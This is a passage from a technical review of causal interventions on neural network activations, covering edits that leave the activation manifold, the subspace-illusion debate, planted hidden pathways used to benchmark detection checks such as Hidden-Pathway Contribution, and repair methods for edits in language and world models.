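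For the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Their scores followed the model's ability more closely, which favors simple maps. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear map would also miss the true encoding if that encoding is nonlinear.

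Testing on new cases helps if they differ enough from the training cases. The nonlinear maps generalised to new sentences, but scored low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A world model needs an equally demanding test, such as training the map on some combinations of positions and speeds and testing edits on others.

The map's training signal also matters. DAS trains its map using the answer that the edited network should give, so a powerful map can learn to supply that answer itself. The inverse map that Brodjian and colleagues used for Othello avoids this problem because its training never includes the correct moves for an edited board. If the transformer predicts those moves after an edit, the map can't have learned to produce them.

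## Edits that leave the range of normal latent states

Ordinary inputs produce only some of the latent states that are mathematically possible, just as the cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle always give a point on a circle of radius 1. A latent vector may have hundreds of coordinates, but a few quantities, such as an object's position and speed, determine most of the variation between scenes. The vectors that a model forms on ordinary inputs therefore lie in a thin, usually curved region called the activation manifold. An edit that moves a vector outside this region gives the later layers an input that training never covered, so nothing in training determined how they should respond.

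### How normal values combine into an abnormal state

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove how easily this happens. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, and an edit copies one coordinate from a source state into a target state, as DAS does after rotating the axes. Take two states on the edge of the disc:

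$$h_{\text{source}} = (r, 0), \qquad h_{\text{target}} = (0, r).$$

Copying the first coordinate gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the origin is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2$. This mixed state is about 41% farther from the origin than any normal state, although each of its coordinates has a normal value.

A region escapes this problem only if it is a Cartesian product, meaning that every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. Any such combination can be built by starting from a state with the right first coordinate and copying in each remaining coordinate from a state that has the right value. If copying never leaves the region, the finished combination must belong to it. If the region is also convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out discs, ellipses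 and tilted boxes.

The speeds of two cars in the same traffic are correlated, so their usual combinations form a tilted ellipse. An edit that correctly speeds up only the leading car may end outside this ellipse. The native counterfactual state would also be unusual, because the situation is unusual. Leaving the normal range is therefore a reason to check an edit, but it does not prove the edit wrong.

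### Straight edits on curved manifolds

An edit can also leave the manifold by moving in a straight line where the manifold bends. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". Its internal states for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. They moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps, either straight across the loop or along a curve fitted to it.

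The model's probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by adding up the distance between the model's outputs and the outputs it produces without edits. The total was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. Across four tasks involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, straight lines scored 2.8 times worse on average.

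They found the same pattern in a recurrent world model trained on Mountain Car, a game where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. An encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers. When they moved this vector in a straight line between two positions of the car, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination. When they moved it along the manifold, the frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill.

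This is direct evidence from a world model, but only about the intermediate states on each path. Both paths end at the same normal state, so a researcher who already knows that state can write it in directly. The problem arises when a researcher adds a multiple of a fixed direction and has to guess how large a multiple to use. The study also estimates how certain the model is of the car's position, using the distance between the edited vector and the average vector for each position. That estimate describes the edited vector, so only the decoded frames show the vector's effect on later computation.

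### How far common edits move

Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models. The first, mean-difference patching, added the difference between the average states of two conditions to change which entity a Llama 3 model associated with which attribute. The second replaced latent states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The third, a version of DAS, swapped part of the latent state between runs of a Llama-based model on a task about prices.

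To compare edited states with natural ones, they used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other when each point takes the most economical destination. For two samples of $N$ states each, it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

where $h_i$ are natural states, $\hat h_i$ are edited ones and $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing them. From this they subtracted a baseline, the distance between the natural states and the natural states that the edits were supposed to imitate. Edited states were further away than the baseline for all three methods.

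The measurements come from different tasks and layers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The distance also counts movement in directions that later layers don't use. And because it compares whole sets of states rather than individual states, an edit that turned every state into a normal but wrong one could score well.

Some edits stay much closer to normal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked steering, patching and added noise in the language model Gemma 3. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths changed by no more than about 10%, which was similar to the variation between ordinary trials. However, these checks are coarse. Two ordinary states in that experiment usually had a similarity of at least 0.997, so they must share a large common component, and a small step in a direction in which ordinary states never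 vary would hardly change either measure.

### When leaving the manifold matters

Whether an edit is misleading depends on what the later layers do with the new state, not only on how far that state is from the normal range. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim the edit is meant to support, and pernicious if it undermines that claim.

The clearest harmless case is a change that later computation ignores. Let $\psi$ be that computation and $X$ a set of latent states. The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that never affect the result:

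$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}.$$

If a layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, for example, adding $(1, -1)$ has no effect, however far it moves the state.

A new combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 in light traffic and both 3 in heavy traffic. Copying the second coordinate from a light-traffic state into a heavy-traffic state gives $(3, 1)$, which never occurs naturally. If later layers depend only on whether the second coordinate is positive, their output will be the same as for $(3, 3)$.

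A pernicious edit may activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small classifier with four inputs and three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The classifier outputs "A" if the units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching is meant to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

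| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer "A", but in case 1 the answer comes only from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced how the network normally classifies states as A. Averaging is part of the problem because the mean of the two natural A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, has a sum of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

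The same edit can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in untested contexts. They add a third answer, C, whose score is $u_3$ plus a signal from the context, minus 1. On a natural B state, the signal must exceed 1.25 for C to win. After the edit in case 1, $u_3$ contributes 0.5, so the signal only has to exceed 0.75. A test with a signal below 0.75 would not reveal the change.

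In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues show that the verdict on an edit depends on the claim being made. They compare the claim that researchers have found *a* pathway that does something with the claim that they have found *the* pathway that does it. An edit through $u_3$ supports the first claim but not the second.

An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still have counterfactual fidelity, because fidelity depends on whether the edited prediction matches the reference counterfactual, whichever units produced it. But a match gives little reason to expect another one in a new situation, since training never shaped that pathway to produce such predictions. It also can't support an explanation of how the model normally makes its predictions.

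### The subspace illusion

Optimised edits are more likely to find such pathways, because the search rewards any change that gives the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case that needs only three hidden units. Their network turns a number $x$ into the state $h = (x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3,$$

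so the output is always $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, which makes it causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, which makes it dormant. Only the third transmits the number.

The network's state is $(1, 0, 1)$ when $x = 1$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ when $x = 5$. Now we patch part of the second state into the first.

| Direction patched | State after the patch | Output |
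|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone does nothing, but patching their sum changes the output exactly as intended. Along the unit vector for that sum, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, the runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$, all of it from the disconnected unit. Patching in this difference adds 2 to both units, and the dormant unit then raises the output by 4, while the third unit still contains the old number.

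Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task that Sutter and colleagues later used, naming the recipient of a gift. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding which person the sentence mentions first, both in the hidden units of an MLP layer that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task and in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched the direction to make the model output the wrong name. Below, a 100% drop means the model on average scores the two names equally, and a larger drop means it scores the wrong name higher.

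| What is patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without a component that provably can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction hardly depends on its disconnected part, here the part that the name-copying attention heads don't use.

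Such directions can be expected in general. When one component writes a variable to the residual stream and a later one uses it, every MLP layer in between also receives the variable. The layer's hidden units vary with the variable, partly in directions that don't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden units feed 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Other combinations of hidden units can write to the variable's direction in the residual stream, even if they never normally do. Adding a disconnected direction that varies with the variable to one of these combinations gives a patch that works, whatever the layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues could find such a patch even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

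### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the pattern will be common but object to calling it an illusion. They regard it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of latent states. Inputs make the hidden units vary along certain directions, and those directions need not be orthogonal to the ones that later layers discard.

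They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, even the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Removing that part and patching along the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect this to increase the loss, but in this network the rescaled patch gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction does. So the objection is right about this example, where neither version of the test identifies the good direction. But the example is unusually unfavourable to the test because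 only one direction affects the output. In GPT-2, the test clearly separated the two directions that DAS had found.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. The measure of preference can exaggerate a small effect, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so one that consistently supplies half of the shift is important. In a factual recall experiment, they also trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to return that pair's answer.

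Patching can't settle the whole disagreement. The three-unit network can be described as computing $x - x + x$, with two parts that normally cancel. If the axes are rotated suitably, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that transmits the number. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but think it unlikely that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel. Their argument is more convincing for GPT-2, where rotating the axes would mix components that have different functions.

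Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked how often successful edits work through hidden pathways by looking for reliance on individual units outside their normal range. They found such reliance in at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B task where they had prevented DAS from using the genuine signal. This check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination of units is abnormal.

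### From one prediction to a rollout

None of these experiments measured how often hidden pathways occur in world models. They very probably do occur there, because the mechanism only needs layers trained on a limited set of states. World models add a complication, because the edited state has to produce later predictions as well as the next one.

In the three-unit network, an edit can make the first prediction correct and still leave a later one wrong. Suppose the network's output $y$ is the predicted position of an object, and the model builds its next latent state from the third unit alone, as $(h_3, 0, h_3)$. On ordinary inputs, this is a good model of an object at rest. After the patch, the state is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the model correctly predicts position 5. But the next state is $(1, 0, 1)$, which puts the object back at position 1. The edit would still pass a test that checked only the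 first prediction after the patch.

Each step of a rollout also supplies a new context in which a dormant change may take effect. A car given an abnormal speed might move correctly along an empty road but pass through the first obstacle, because the computation that predicts collisions responds differently to the edited state. This hypothetical example follows the same logic as the context signal in the classifier.

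The dynamics may instead pull an abnormal state back to the manifold, but the state can return to the wrong place. For example, the edit that should turn the pendulum from upright, $(1, 0)$, to 60 degrees, about $(0.5, 0.87)$, must change both the cosine and the sine. If it changes only the cosine, giving $(0.5, 0)$, a model that rescales its state to length 1 at the next step will restore $(1, 0)$ and erase the edit. If it changes only the sine, rescaling $(1, 0.87)$ gives an angle of about 41 degrees. The rescaled state is normal, so checking its normality at that point could not reveal that the angle is wrong.

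*FORCE* (2026) measured how edits faded in a video world model that represents relations between pairs of objects. When the model recalculated the edited relation from its own predicted state at every step, the relation drifted back towards its unedited value. After 10 steps, an edit that removed a relation had lost 80% of its effect and three other edits had lost 13–29%. After 21 steps, the removal had no effect left and the others had lost about two thirds. Holding the edited relation fixed preserved the edits' effects. The cause of the fading is less certain than the fading itself. The edited relation may have been normal, and the edits may have faded because the objects' predicted positions and movements still implied the old relation.

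A state can also be abnormal as a whole even when every vector in it is normal. In Rayworld, the simulation of two drifting discs, Brodjian and colleagues ran their transformer on the full history of an edited world and copied the resulting vector for the latest frame into the original run. The model had produced the copied vector itself, but the edit failed at the input to the first layer, where it is equivalent to replacing the latest frame. The edit worked from the first layer's output onwards and was almost exact from the middle of the network. Replacing only the latest frame in the input also failed, replacing two frames worked moderately well, and replacing three matched the inverse map. The earlier frames are also part of the state, and a single new frame is inconsistent with them.

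A single edit can persist. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Yang Liu and Yuming Chen (2026) edited the latent state of a recurrent model of two colliding objects once, and the change lasted through 12 steps. They had trained the model on locally edited trajectories as well as ordinary ones, so the situations their edits created were much closer to its training data than an illegal Othello board is to the data of a network trained only on legal games.

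## Detecting and preventing misleading edits

An edit can produce the right prediction through computation that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, and checking the prediction alone won't detect this. The obvious safeguard is to measure how far the edited state lies from the states that ordinary inputs produce.

### Distance from normal states

The simplest measure is the distance from the edited vector to its nearest neighbour in a sample of normal states. A local principal component check instead fits a flat surface through a group of nearby normal states and measures how far the edited vector lies from that surface. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal states:

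$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a step is larger when normal states vary little in its direction. Suppose a latent state consists only of the speeds of two cars in the same traffic, each with variance 1, and the speeds have a correlation of 0.8. Starting from the mean, raising both speeds by 1 gives a distance of about 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 3.16, even though the two steps have the same Euclidean length.

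*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library that includes this check for reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The library flags patches that land far from normal states, then classes a flagged patch as harmless if it hardly changes the score and pernicious if it changes the score a lot. This rule doesn't suit counterfactual edits, because researchers often want a large change in the prediction. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

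Grant and colleagues propose measuring effects more directly. Their test isolates the part of the edited state that lies outside the local surface, adds it to a range of normal states, and records the largest change in the output. If the output hardly changes, the abnormal part is probably harmless, but the test can miss changes that appear only in contexts outside the evaluation set.

Measuring an edited state's distance from normal states can also raise false alarms. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a world model to predict how valuable future states are for reaching a goal, without requiring its latent states to match those that the encoder forms from images. In a simulated maze, the model's rollouts left the region of normal states, yet the agent still reached its goal. For a model like this, it would be fairer to measure distance from the states in ordinary rollouts than from encoded images. But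 this result is about planning, and a predicted value can be right even if the latent state no longer shows where the agent would be, which is usually what a counterfactual question is about.

### Planting pathways on purpose

Testing these checks requires edits with known mechanisms, which real networks don't provide. In September 2026, Liu and Chen created such edits for *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

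In the agreement task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, they chose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An edit to the residual stream succeeds if the model then gives the answer that fits a noun of the other number or gender, such as "she" after "king".

Each planted unit computes

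$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes $u^\top x$ above $b$ switches the unit on. Each model received 24 such units at a time. Half of them used directions in which normal states vary a lot, so an edit could trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The rest used directions in which normal states hardly vary.

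The pathways came in four families:

- **Silent:** new units write directly to the model's output.
- **Hijacked:** the pathway drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** the pathway spreads the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the pathway drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

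Liu and Chen could switch the planted pathways off and run each edit again. If a successful edit stopped working, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways, for comparison. The edits included replacing a whole vector, adding mean differences at up to five times their normal strength, and several versions of DAS.

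They scored each check by its AUROC, which is the probability that the check rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

The nearest-neighbour and local principal component distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and Grant and colleagues' test from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway.

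A score below 0.5 means wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to normal states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger change. The effect depends partly on how strongly they connected the planted pathways to the answer, so naturally occurring pathways may not show the same reversal. Still, the result is strong evidence against trusting an edit merely because it stays close to normal states.

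When Liu and Chen included failed edits and looked for any decision that depended mainly on a pathway, the nearest-neighbour distance did better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84. Large pushes are more likely to switch a pathway on, and the distance detects them. But it is of little help to a researcher who already has a set of successful edits and needs to know which ones to trust.

### Testing the computation after the edit

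Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the later layers instead of the edited vector. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Make the edit and note which answer the model gives.
3. Run the edited model again, this time forcing each later neuron into its normal range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
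4. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the two answers after the edit, and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ the same difference with the neurons held in range. Then

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median of } |m| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the edit used abnormal activity to produce a preference as large as the model typically has on an ordinary prompt.

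The small classifier from Grant and colleagues shows why this can work. Its third unit is zero on every natural state, so clamping sets that unit back to zero. This reduces the score of the edit in case 1 from 0.5 to 0, and the edit no longer produces the answer "A". Clamping doesn't change the score of the edit in case 2, because that edit works through the first unit, at a value that also occurs naturally.

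The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each family across the four models and two tasks. Again, it covers only successful edits.

| Pathway family | Nearest neighbour | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacked | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

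The high scores on silent pathways are only a sanity check, because Liu and Chen produced the labels by switching the pathway off, and clamping a silent unit to its normal range of zero is almost the same operation. The hijacked and distributed pathways are harder because they use neurons that are also active normally, but they still push those neurons outside their normal range.

The basic test fails on in-range pathways because no individual neuron has an abnormal value to correct. On the three larger models, HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Liu and Chen tried a version that first projects each layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar normal patterns for the same answer, which can correct an abnormal combination of individually normal values. This raised the score to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, it scored 0.57 for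 GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, where no check in the study was reliably better than guessing.

HPC covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which distorts the estimate.

Liu and Chen tested HPC on language models and a small synthetic classifier, and applying it to a world model would require some changes. A world model predicts positions or images, so there is no small set of answers for grouping the ordinary runs. One could instead use runs with similar predictions and repeat the clamping at every step of the rollout. More fundamentally, some edits create situations that no ordinary run resembles, such as an unreachable Othello board. Unusual activity may then be part of the correct computation, and clamping it would wrongly count against the edit.

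### Optimised edits and hidden pathways

The benchmark also shows that optimised edits can readily exploit hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

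DAS edits can trigger pathways that weren't there when DAS was trained. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified Pythia models, then applied its edits to the versions with planted pathways at up to four times the normal strength. On the gender task, 39–63% of the successful edits worked mainly through silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. A direction found without any planted shortcut can still become misleading if the edit goes too far along it.

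These figures don't show how common hidden pathways are in real networks. Ordinary edits to unmodified models hardly ever relied on out-of-range activity (an HPC above 1). Liu and Chen also trained DAS on Pythia-6.9B while excluding the main direction of variation and the direction DAS had found earlier. It still succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples, but none of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

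The exception noted earlier, in Qwen2.5-7B, arose on the agreement task under the same restriction. All the suspicious successes came from edits at the last word of the prompt, where whole-vector patches produced none. These cases are good candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, but Liu and Chen can't confirm this because there are no known pathways to switch off.

They then applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through in-range pathways. Pathways that push neurons out of range therefore seem rare in these tasks, but the frequency of in-range pathways remains unknown.

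### Copying and imitating real states

The most direct way to prevent an abnormal state is to copy a complete state from a run in which the changed situation occurred. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen did this with their recurrent world model of two colliding objects. They fed the changed velocity to the model through its normal input, subtracted the original latent state from the resulting one, and added the whole difference to the original. In all 1,536 tests on newly trained models, this reproduced the state produced by the changed input, and its rollout, to within numerical error.

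The agreement is unsurprising, since adding the full difference gives the native state. It does confirm that the editing procedure works, so if a smaller edit fails, the software isn't the cause. But copying a state requires solving much of the original problem first, because a simulator has to supply the changed situation. The model could then predict from that input without any edit.

Copying a latent vector from an unrelated episode doesn't require the simulator, but it changes every other variable along with the intended one. In a transformer, the copied vector must also be consistent with the vectors at earlier positions, which is why replacing only the latest frame failed in Rayworld.

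Grant and colleagues use real states as training targets instead, with a method called the counterfactual-latent loss. For each edit, they collect natural states in which every relevant variable has the value it should have after the edit. The average of these states is the target $h_{\text{CL}}$. For an edited state $\hat h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}} = \frac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac12\, \frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat h \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}.$$

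The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Adding a small multiple of this loss to ordinary DAS training on a Llama-based model moved the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate.

In a second experiment, on artificial latent vectors, Grant and colleagues applied the loss only to the directions that encode the variables and left out the usual training signal. The distance between edited and natural states along the encoded features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. The map also transferred better to a new group of classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, accuracy after the transfer tended to be lower when edited states were farther from natural ones, and this distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Like the inverse map for Othello,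 this version is trained without the correct output, so it can't learn to supply the answer itself.

The main difficulty is finding suitable targets. In the Llama experiment, the existing data contained few matching states, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a new input for each edit. Averaging can also create an abnormal target. If the variables include a pendulum's speed but not its angle, the average might combine states at opposite angles, whose cosines and sines cancel to $(0, 0)$. A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge and the planted-pathway results show.

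Grant and colleagues didn't test the loss on a world model, but the method would suit one with a simulator. The simulator could create the exact changed situation for each training example, and the model's native state for that situation would replace the average. The learned edit could then work in new situations without the simulator. Training the world model itself on edited trajectories, as Yang Liu and Yuming Chen did, uses the simulator more.

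### Penalising abnormal computation

When training DAS, Liu and Chen tried adding a penalty to the loss based on how far activity in the later layers was from the patterns in ordinary runs with the intended answer. The search therefore favored edits that both gave the right answer and led to normal computation afterwards.

On the gender task with GPT-2, when silent, hijacked or distributed pathways were present, the penalty cut the share of successes that ran mainly through such a pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, which seems a small loss for such a large change in mechanism.

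The penalty worked much less well when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the genuine signal. There were fewer successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still ran mainly through planted pathways. A penalty can favour the natural route only if the edit can use it. This limitation matters for world models that have merged two situations or don't use the variable that the researcher wants to edit.

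Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2. Computing it requires records of normal activity but no simulator, although DAS training still requires the correct output for each edit. In a world model, the penalty could also discourage correct edits that lead to situations missing from the records.

### Projecting an edited state back

Another approach makes the edit first and repairs the state afterwards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream vectors from a language model. It learns to turn noise into realistic activations. To repair an edited vector $h^*$, they rescale it and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

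$$h_{\text{noisy}} = (1-t)\,h^* + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad t = 0.5,$$

then remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides many of the abnormal details, and the diffusion model fills in more typical ones. A larger $t$ allows more repair but preserves less of the edit.

Luo and colleagues used this to steer language models towards positive sentiment, particular personas and the features of a sparse autoencoder. Repaired edits generally expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. Diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU.

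These tests don't measure counterfactual fidelity, because they used another language model to judge the concept and the fluency, and a fluent continuation can still be wrong. The projection also changes states that need no repair. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unedited vectors, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05. A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.20, but an edit that changes nothing should leave the prediction unchanged.

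The diffusion model also receives only the noisy edited state, not the original, and it tends to produce states that were common in training. This is risky for unusual counterfactuals. In the diver example, projection might restore the water or turn the empty pool into a gymnasium. The model also processes each position in the text separately, so it can't ensure that the edited vector is consistent with earlier ones.

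The closest equivalent in a world model is *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026). It uses DINO-WM, which represents an image as a grid of vectors and predicts the next grid. A second network, trained on real transitions, estimates how a predicted grid would have to change to plausibly follow the current one. A large change signals an error, and applying part of that change corrects the prediction.

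The method was tested on the model's own mistakes in two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, not on deliberate edits. It separated the worse half of predictions from the better half with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of normal states. Correcting a single prediction reduced its error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. In a rollout, the benefit of one correction disappeared immediately. Correcting every step on Wall reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth.

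Neither the diffusion model nor MEND needs a simulator, given enough recorded states or transitions. But MEND would have to start after a deliberate edit and treat the edited state as the current one. Otherwise it would flag the edit itself, since a wall can't vanish between frames in the real environment. Repeated corrections would also make the rollout depend on both the world model and the second network, so its accuracy would no longer show what the world model alone had learned.

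Alrasheed and colleagues point out that any projection can correct only the part of an error that moves the state away from plausible states. It would therefore not correct the pendulum that ended up at 41 degrees instead of 60, because 41 degrees is also plausible.

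## Editing a recurrent model once and letting it run

The Othello experiments scored only the first move after an edit. Testing a whole rollout requires a model that can run without new input and a simulator that supplies the reference counterfactual at every step. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen had both in their August 2026 study of two colliding discs. They edited the model's latent state once, let it run for 12 steps, and compared each rollout with the simulator's path after the same change of velocity.

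### The discs and the model

Two discs of radius 0.25 move in a square box, bouncing off its walls and off each other. Each disc has a horizontal and vertical position and velocity, so eight numbers describe the scene. The simulator has no randomness, so these numbers determine everything that follows, and each edit has exactly one reference counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that recordings alone can't determine a counterfactual, but the proof depends on a hidden disturbance, which this simulator doesn't have.

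For each visible frame, the model receives the position and velocity of both discs, with a little noise added, instead of an image. It receives frames 0 to 4, nothing for frames 5 and 6, and then frame 7, where the edit takes place.

The latent state has 192 numbers. Each disc has 48 numbers of memory and 16 that the model computes from the latest observation, or from its own prediction when there is no observation. The two discs share the remaining 64 as memory. The design is close to an RSSM without the random draws.

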